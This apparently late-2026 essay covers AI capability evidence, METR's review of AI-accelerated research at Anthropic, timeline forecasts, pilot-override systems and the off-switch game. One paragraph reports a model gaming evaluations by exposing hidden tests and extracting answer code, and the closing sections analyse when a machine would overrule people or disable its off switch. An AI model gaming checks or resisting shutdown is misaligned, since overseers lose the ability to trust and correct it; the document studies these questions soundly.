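AI has meanwhile settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. It has also beaten doctors at work that seems to need judgement. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* in October. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming the disease. On very hard cases from the *New England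 Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

Human abilities tend to go together, which is the only reason it seems contradictory for a system to prove the Riemann hypothesis but fail to count coffee mugs. Kelly and colleagues found that, across 19 kinds of question, the ones that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (a correlation of −0.64). People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. So a model's success at something only brilliant people can do is a poor guide to how it will handle ordinary work.

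A system can also be useful in mathematics even if it fails on almost every attempt. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one proof, and a computer can discard the 495 or so failures. Without a way to check the proofs, the model's answer would be wrong 99 times out of 100. In Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, one wrong answer in sixteen spoils the result. Most decisions at work have no reliable checker that could turn occasional success into steady success.

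The medical study is harder to explain this way, because MAI-DxO got no feedback during a case on whether it was on the right track. It had to decide what to find out next and when it had enough information. Sceptics have often said machines would lack this kind of judgement. Its lead over the physicians was large, though they were generalists working on cases that in practice they might have referred to a specialist. The cases were also easier than work on a hospital ward in some ways. Someone had already set the goal of naming the disease, and each case had a known answer. Developers can use known answers to measure and improve a system, even if the system has no access to them while it works. On a ward, the patient may have no diagnosable disease, or may care more about going home than about finding the cause.

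### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Forecasters who expect AI systems to develop judgement soon rely on carry-over, the idea that training on checkable tasks also makes models better at everything else. If there were no carry-over, and developers had no other way to improve performance on hard-to-check tasks, models would get better at mathematics and programming but not at those tasks. If carry-over were complete, performance on both kinds of task would improve at about the same pace.

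AI is clearly improving at hard-to-check tasks. Todd's main argument is that people mistake AI's weaker performance on these tasks for a lack of progress, and he thinks it is only a couple of years behind on them. Besides the LMCA scores, he cites a benchmark of realistic legal work from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. GPT-5.4 could not complete any of its tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, dismissed AI's output as mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days work that would usually take people with advanced finance degrees at his firm weeks or months.

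Todd also cites evidence on sales and taste. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and readers in a New York Times quiz preferred AI-written passages to those of famous authors more than half the time. By his figures, about 20% of books are more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, so on average they each earn about 44% as much as other books. People evidently buy this writing, but readers' preference for a short passage does not show that a model can judge whether a whole book is worth writing.

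OpenAI's internal record is more useful because it covers real jobs over several months. On research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents succeeded without help 35% of the time in October, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run finished models, even though code is usually easier to test. Ease of checking is evidently only one of the things that affect how hard a task is for AI.

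Some evidence also suggests that the fastest gains have not spread. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures since developers began training models to reason, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. It tests whether models can write programs for unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. A computer can score WeirdML too, so the extra speed may not have carried over even to a similar task with checkable answers. Epoch AI cautions that it has only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, too little to be sure of detecting a change.

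METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that conclusion to verifiable tasks. The main evidence was a contest to train a small language model quickly, where the result is a number.

Training on automatic scores can also teach models to cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models do this. But if rewards for passing tests are part of the cause, models trained on checkable tasks are learning, in part, how to satisfy the checker, and that does not help them with work that has no checker.

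None of this evidence directly measures whether training on mathematics and programming improves a model's other work. Developers usually change several things between versions, including the amount of text a model learns from and the human ratings they use to train it. Any of these changes could have improved a model's legal work or its assessment of arguments. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of one model, give one extra training on mathematics and programming only, and have experts compare their legal advice or research plans without knowing which copy produced which.

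Until someone does this at the scale of the leading models, partial carry-over fits the results best. Models are improving at many tasks that no program can score, including some that people once thought only experts could do. The gains seem smallest where a good choice depends on future events, as with the research proposals in TASTE. Todd similarly thinks research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, though probably still fast. He expects models to match experts on LMCA in 2028. If they do, but still score no better than chance on TASTE, they will have learned to assess arguments but not to choose which research projects to start.

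## Whether AI will speed up AI research, and the dates forecasters give

A model that is poor at choosing research projects can still speed up research, because researchers also spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and checking results. The size of this speedup affects the forecast dates more than any other open question. Data centres take years to build, and chips, electricity and money limit their number. Finding better algorithms depends more on how quickly researchers can try out ideas, so if AI does most of that work, progress no longer depends on chips alone.

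At the growth rates given earlier, the computing power used for training grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. If researchers found improvements three times as fast, algorithms would become 27 times as efficient in a year (3 × 3 × 3), and effective compute would grow about 100-fold. A milestone that needs a million times today's effective compute would be 5.7 years away at the old rate and three at the new one. Cotra assumed in her biological anchors forecast that algorithms would improve at a fixed rate, so the forecast left this effect out.

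### What METR found at Anthropic

Until this autumn, outsiders knew about such speed-ups mainly from what AI companies chose to disclose. Then Anthropic let METR examine its records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

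Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate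 its gains since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. But Anthropic's newer, unreleased models kept improving at the faster rate, which makes a single jump less likely.

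METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

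People were still in charge of the research. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR believed AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So far, then, the speed-up comes mainly from people working faster with AI.

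Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said these details could speed up other developers. Readers are left with a benchmark estimate that could be as low as 1.1 and METR's assurance that the redacted evidence supports a higher figure.

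METR's assurance deserves some weight, because METR controlled its own conclusions and the result was higher than some well-informed outsiders had predicted. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR also depends on companies to keep giving it access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's work. A check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities was also planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion.

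Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, according to Brinsa. The access revealed that a private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

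Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Shortly before the review appeared, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

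### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling a company's overall progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Cotra reckoned that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widened this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
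2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two are about equally important and that AI speeds up only the labour. The rate of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by 2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. To keep up the new pace, labour has to go on growing faster than it used to, and hiring can't supply that. Several months into the acceleration, Cotra thought researchers might need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

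The growth rates given earlier allow a check on the first two steps. If algorithms account for a share s of normal progress, and overall progress becomes g times as fast, then:

speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (g − 1) ÷ s

speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithms)²

The share s is 45% if algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and 64% if they become ten times as efficient, which is Anson Ho's best guess. Those two values produce the ranges in this table:

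| Overall progress | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Speed-up needed in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× as fast | 1.5 to 1.7× | 2 to 3× |
| 1.7× as fast | 2.1 to 2.5× | 4 to 6× |
| 2× as fast | 2.6 to 3.2× | 7 to 10× |
| 3× as fast | 4.1 to 5.4× | 17 to 29× |

The row for 1.7 reflects METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a doubling (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7). Cotra's range of 4 to 9 is therefore a fair reading of METR's central estimate. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, which implies a labour speed-up of anywhere from 2 to 29.

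The result also depends on how far labour can substitute for experiments. Greenblatt has suggested that labour matters slightly more than computing power, with an exponent of 0.55 where Cotra used 0.5. This lowers Cotra's range to between 3.5 and 7.4. If the exponent were only 0.3, the range would be 10 to 39. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that experiments alone limit the search for better algorithms, so in it no amount of labour could produce the speed-up. If METR is right about Anthropic, that assumption is wrong, at least for now.

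Cotra found some support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In its 2025 trial, software developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about that much. When METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers in the spring, the median respondent said AI tripled the speed of their work but increased its value between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

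An estimate based on output is lower. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this would make research √8, or about 2.8, times as fast overall if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else. That figure could be too high, because AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same task, and it makes people more willing to write programs they don't much need. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

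By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up would require a hundred times as much code. Either AI also helps a lot with the thinking and planning, or researchers sped up enormously between the spring and October, or Cotra's figure of ten is too high. Of her three steps, the one about easy improvements running out is the least certain, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast the company's ideas are getting harder to find.

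Cotra likens a tenfold speed-up to getting ten days to work for every calendar day. Giving each researcher nine assistants would not be equivalent, because ten people can't think through one difficult problem ten times as fast as one person can. If the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it feeds on itself is a separate question from how large the speed-up is today.

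### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 version of the anchors model, separated these questions in *Updates from METR report* (2026), a week after METR's report. He describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces better AI. He asks whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed.

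Suppose that, with no new chips, AI researchers take six months to make an improvement. If the improved AI then makes each step take 20% less time than the one before, the steps take 6, 4.8, 3.8 months and so on, and any number of them takes less than 30 months in total. That is Good's intelligence explosion, and it continues until something outside the research process stops it. If each step instead takes 20% longer than the one before, because good ideas are running out faster than AI can replace them, progress gradually slows, even though AI does the research in this case too.

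Davidson judged each part of the loop separately:

| Part of the loop | What the evidence suggests | Change in Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour adds to total research effort | Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute | Stronger, but a shortage of computing power could still slow it later |
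| More effort produces better AI | Some of the recent gains came more easily than expected, for example from reinforcement learning | Slightly stronger |

He updated strongly towards earlier dates for automated AI research, because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards an explosion, because that depends on how the loop behaves after full automation, which Anthropic has not reached.

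The main doubt is whether there will be enough computing power for experiments. Anthropic's researchers doubled the pace without running short of it, which is evidence against the view of some economists that extra labour would barely help. But a company that has mostly been short of people can gain a lot from extra labour before computing power for experiments becomes the limit. Davidson also considered that many algorithms may become useful only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. In that case, automated researchers could run out of improvements that work at the current scale and would have to wait for new chips.

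METR reported that it saw no bottlenecks ahead, which is evidence against both possibilities, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Part of Davidson's argument still applies even if AI didn't cause the recent speed-up. If the same amount of human effort produced faster progress, improvements must have been easier to find than expected, which strengthens the last part of the loop. He still thought the question could go either way. Without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he considers more than the world can handle.

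Growth in computing power would also continue to speed up research. Kwa calculated that if computing power for experiments grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as fast, research output would rise 5.1-fold under Greenblatt's exponents. AI's help with labour alone would only double it. Progress could therefore become very fast before AI crossed a threshold that excludes the speedup from growth in computing power.

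### Other companies report less

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

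Both statements could be true. If new ideas had become twice as hard to find and AI had doubled what researchers could do, progress would continue at its old rate, and AI would be a major reason it had not slowed. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors, which it can do while people direct every step. The pace may also have changed in the six weeks between the statements, although that is a short time for a trend to appear. The October report is the better evidence because it includes a measurement, but DeepMind was assessing itself.

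*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI now do about three days' work for every day a human researcher works. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as such figures suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Cotra's argument leads to the same expectation, because if labour and experiments are equally important, four times the labour only doubles the rate of discovery.

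### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

METR's report had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its authors had moved their dates later after publishing the scenario in 2025, then slightly earlier in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave separate forecasts for an "Automated Coder". They define this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can:

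| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One of their methods can be done by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled the speed of coding, which is a gain of 1 if the gain is the speed-up minus 1. He assumed that the gain doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would work 20 times as fast as an unaided programmer, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Starting from a speed-up of 1.04, roughly the lowest he considered plausible, would make the initial gain one twenty-fifth as large but delay the date by only about two years. The date is more sensitive to the doubling time. If the gain doubled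 every ten months instead of every five, an Automated Coder would arrive in early 2030.

The forecasters also graded their scenario in August and found that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as it had predicted. At 80% of the predicted speed, something the scenario expected after 20 months would take 25.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that the use of AI was by itself making progress 1.7 times as fast. This put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario, which had a less than 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their August model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human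 researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

They reached the new date by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
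| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated each research task | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report for themselves | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's data about itself. If AI's actual speed-up is a factor of 1.3, several of the dates move later together. The authors also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

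The February date also depends on an assumption that recent tests make doubtful. In the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI in September 2026 already judges which research to pursue as well as a median human researcher. But the newest models chose between research proposals no better than chance on TASTE. AI might choose better when it designs experiments with quick, measurable results, but the method behind the February date works only if that is enough to run a whole research programme.

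Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the gap he found between the task lengths in the scenario and those that agents manage in real work at OpenAI and Google. His finding and METR's estimate could both be right, because a researcher who directs many agents and corrects them every few minutes can work much faster even if none of the agents could finish a day's work alone. It is harder to see how such agents could replace the researcher within a year, so Naam's evidence counts more against the 2027 date than against the current speed-up.

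### Comparing the forecasts

Other forecasters use different milestones, and a comparison of dates alone makes them appear to disagree more than they do:

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher, as defined above | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
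| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
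| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg and Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, define AGI differently, which could easily explain a gap of a year or two between their forecasts. By minimal AGI, Legg means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. He gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 and called that figure provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, which most people would fail. A system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In October he expected AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

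For AI research alone, the AI Futures Project, OpenAI and Patel all expect a major milestone between 2027 and about the end of 2028. OpenAI has set the later date, although its goal looks easier. Its automated researcher would still work under human supervision, while a superhuman AI researcher would replace the human team. OpenAI's date is also a target, so it doesn't show how likely the company thinks success is.

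Forecasters who expect fast progress put only a year or two between AI that matches the best AI researchers and AI that matches the best experts in every field. Patel allows about two years. The AI Futures Project allows less, since it gives both milestones a substantial chance of being reached in the same year. These gaps give a rough idea of how much a forecast's date depends on the milestone chosen.

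Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is at least ten years later than Patel's date for AI surpassing experts in every field. If full automation includes physical work, part of this gap comes from the difference between the two milestones, because companies would have to build enormous numbers of robots even after AI could control them. Someone could therefore expect AI to surpass every expert in 2028 and still not expect full automation until 2040.

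Erdil's other estimate shows that he does disagree with the faster forecasts, though. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of a similar milestone before 2028, which is roughly two to three times as high for a deadline a year earlier. Erdil's estimate is slightly narrower, because AI could surpass experts without an intelligence explosion, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

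Forecasters disagree mostly about what happens once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects the loop that Davidson described to run quickly and its gains to carry over to nearly all other work. Someone who accepts METR's estimate can still expect a long delay if they think that experiments will soon run short of computing power, or that skill at well-specified tasks will carry over poorly to work that nobody can check quickly.

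Politics could also delay the dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters want one. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI's chief scientist said he hoped for a slowdown. Neither company has announced that it will stop automating research. OpenAI says whether and how to proceed should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

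Repeating METR's assessment in late 2027 would help show which of these forecasts are more accurate. If AI's effect compounds as Cotra's extrapolation requires, Anthropic should by then be improving its models at many times the old rate. If it is still improving them at about twice the old rate, AI will probably have become more useful to researchers, because maintaining that rate takes more help as ideas get harder to find, but the explosion will not have started on schedule.

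## When a machine would overrule a person

The forecasters gave dates for machines that can do the work of AI researchers or other experts, but a machine needs far less ability to overrule a person. Two aircraft systems have overruled pilots using software that follows fixed rules. One has saved 12 pilots, and the other played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

### Two systems that take over from pilots

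A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at more than 8 G (eight times the force of gravity), which drained the blood from his brain. Within seconds his jet fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet. He had less than four seconds to live when the jet rolled upright, climbed and levelled off by itself, as Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery*, an article in Airman Magazine. The software responsible was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which works in four steps:

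1. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights.
2. If the jet is about to hit the ground, it warns the pilot.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright and starts a 5-G climb.
4. Once the path is clear, it returns control to the pilot.

The designers of the ground collision avoidance system ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions of the technology, explains why preventing collisions comes last. A system that cannot verify its orientation sensors should switch itself off, because it might otherwise fly a working aircraft into the ground. If a system keeps interrupting normal flying, pilots will turn it off and lose its protection.

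Pilots insisted on having the final say, so engineers at first let them override the system at any moment. Tests in 1998 changed the engineers' minds. According to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a magazine account of the tests, a wrong movement of the stick lasting 0.3 seconds could make the jet lose hundreds of feet of height. The engineers then blocked the pilot from rolling or turning the jet during a recovery, so a confused pilot could not ruin it by accident. A pilot who wanted control could still switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick, or by pushing with 19 pounds of force.

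A machine can overrule a disoriented pilot but not an unconscious one, who isn't making a decision. On one test flight, the crew imitated a pilot in night-vision goggles who had lost sight of the horizon and believed he was flying level while he was diving. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) overrules such a pilot's choice of course, but he would certainly want it to. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

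The other system flew on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose engines were larger and sat higher than the previous model's. To compensate, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to make the plane feel to pilots like earlier 737s, according to Fortune (2020). MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to right the aircraft, according to ASIS International. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

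The pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, but first they had to work out what was wrong. Congressional investigators accused Boeing of concealing the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to KSL's *US House report*. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for it. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, Courthouse News reported. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator. Boeing employees later asked about repeated activations and the single sensor, but the company did not investigate thoroughly, according to CBS News.

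| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The predicted path hits the ground and the pilot has not responded to a warning | One sensor reports that the nose is too high |
| Doubtful sensor data | Switches itself off | Acts anyway |
| Scope | One recovery, then returns control | Pushes the nose down repeatedly |
| What the pilot knows | Sees and hears a warning | Gets no warning, and may not know the system exists |
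| How the pilot takes control back | Paddle switch or a firm push on the stick | Cuts power to the stabiliser motor, after identifying the fault |

Auto GCAS is at about level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, because it gives the pilot a short time to respond before it acts. MCAS was near the top. Engineers decided in advance when each system should override the pilot, and in both MCAS crashes the system did what they had built it to do. Auto GCAS takes over only when a crash is nearly certain and the pilot has almost certainly failed to notice, whereas MCAS relied on a single sensor without checking whether its reading was correct.

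### The off-switch game

More capable machines might estimate for themselves how likely they and their users are to be wrong. People have long worried about whether such a machine would let them stop it. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

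A robot with orders to fetch coffee can't fetch it once somebody has switched the robot off. It therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a machine whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. It has three options:

- It can act immediately, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
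- It can tell the person what it plans to do, and let her approve the plan or switch it off.
- It can switch itself off.

Suppose an AI agent manages a shop's stock and is considering whether to drop a supplier. Dropping the supplier is worth +10 to the owner with probability p, and −10 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks the owner, she makes the wrong choice with probability e. The expected values are:

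acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

In the second line, the first term covers good plans the owner approves, and the second term covers bad plans she approves by mistake. Plans she rejects are worth 0.

If the owner never makes mistakes, e is 0 and deferring yields 10p. At p = 0.95 that is 9.5, compared with 9 for acting, because the owner blocks the one plan in twenty that would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for such a machine than acting or stopping, and is strictly better if the action might turn out either well or badly.

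Real owners make mistakes. For p above one half, the agent does better by acting once e exceeds 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the chance that the agent's own plan is bad, it should overrule the owner when she is wrong more often than it is. (For p below one half, acting is worse than stopping, and the agent should ask the owner only if e is below p.)

| Chance that the plan is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring is no worse |
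|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

It is sometimes plainly right for a machine to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's decisions are far more likely to be right than the toddler's.

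A fixed error rate is a simplification. In their own model, people err mostly when little is at stake. The chance that a person allows an action worth U is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))

Here β measures how error-prone the person is. When β is 2, she makes the wrong choice 38% of the time if the action is worth +1 or −1, but only 0.7% of the time if it is worth +10 or −10. If people behave like this, a machine has more reason to defer on important decisions than on trivial ones. But some important decisions are also hard to understand, and people may do badly at them for that reason.

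If the machine's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the benefit of deferring comes down to two terms:

benefit of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how strongly the person's approval depends on whether the action is good for her, and C is the chance that she goes against the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains from her knowledge, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is what the machine would lose if her interventions were random. A lightning strike can also switch off a machine, but its S is zero because it carries no information about what people want, so the machine gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning.

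### What greater ability changes

As machines get better at predicting the results of their actions, p moves towards 0 or 1 on more decisions. If its owner errs 10% of the time, the agent in the table should defer to her until it is more than 90% sure, then overrule her. Its goal doesn't change, and it acts in her interest throughout. This is good support for the forecast's fourth claim, because even a well-meaning machine with excellent judgement would have a growing reason to overrule people.

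This result assumes that the human error rate stays the same, but a more capable agent might also explain its plans better. If its explanations cut the owner's error rate from 10% to 2%, it should defer until it is 98% sure. Higher stakes can also favor deferring. If a bad plan loses 100 instead of 10, an agent that is 95% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than 34% of the time, up from 5%. Better prediction also removes only part of the agent's uncertainty. An agent may forecast the shop's profits perfectly and still not know how much the owner values her friendship with the supplier.

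The agent must also be right about its own reliability. Suppose it puts p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6. It therefore acts, which is worth 2 on average, when asking an owner who errs 10% of the time would have been worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. MCAS was in effect an overconfident machine, although it never calculated a probability.

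The owner usually can't tell whether an agent deserves its confidence, so she could require it to ask her every time. If its 95% confidence is accurate, she loses 0.5 per decision under this rule (9 − 8.5). If the true figure is 60%, she gains 3 (5 − 2). The rule is worth adopting if she thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the agent is this overconfident. Few people could rule that out for a new system, but they might eventually be able to after a long record of accurate predictions.

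### What the game leaves out

In the game, the machine is designed to have the right goal. If a developer instead trains the shop's agent to maximise monthly sales, but the owner also cares about her staff and her reputation, the agent can learn little from her objections about how to raise sales. It therefore gains almost nothing by listening to her, and has a reason to disable its off switch whenever she is likely to get in the way, even if her judgement is excellent. Greater ability would give it more ways to disable the switch without removing its reason to do so.

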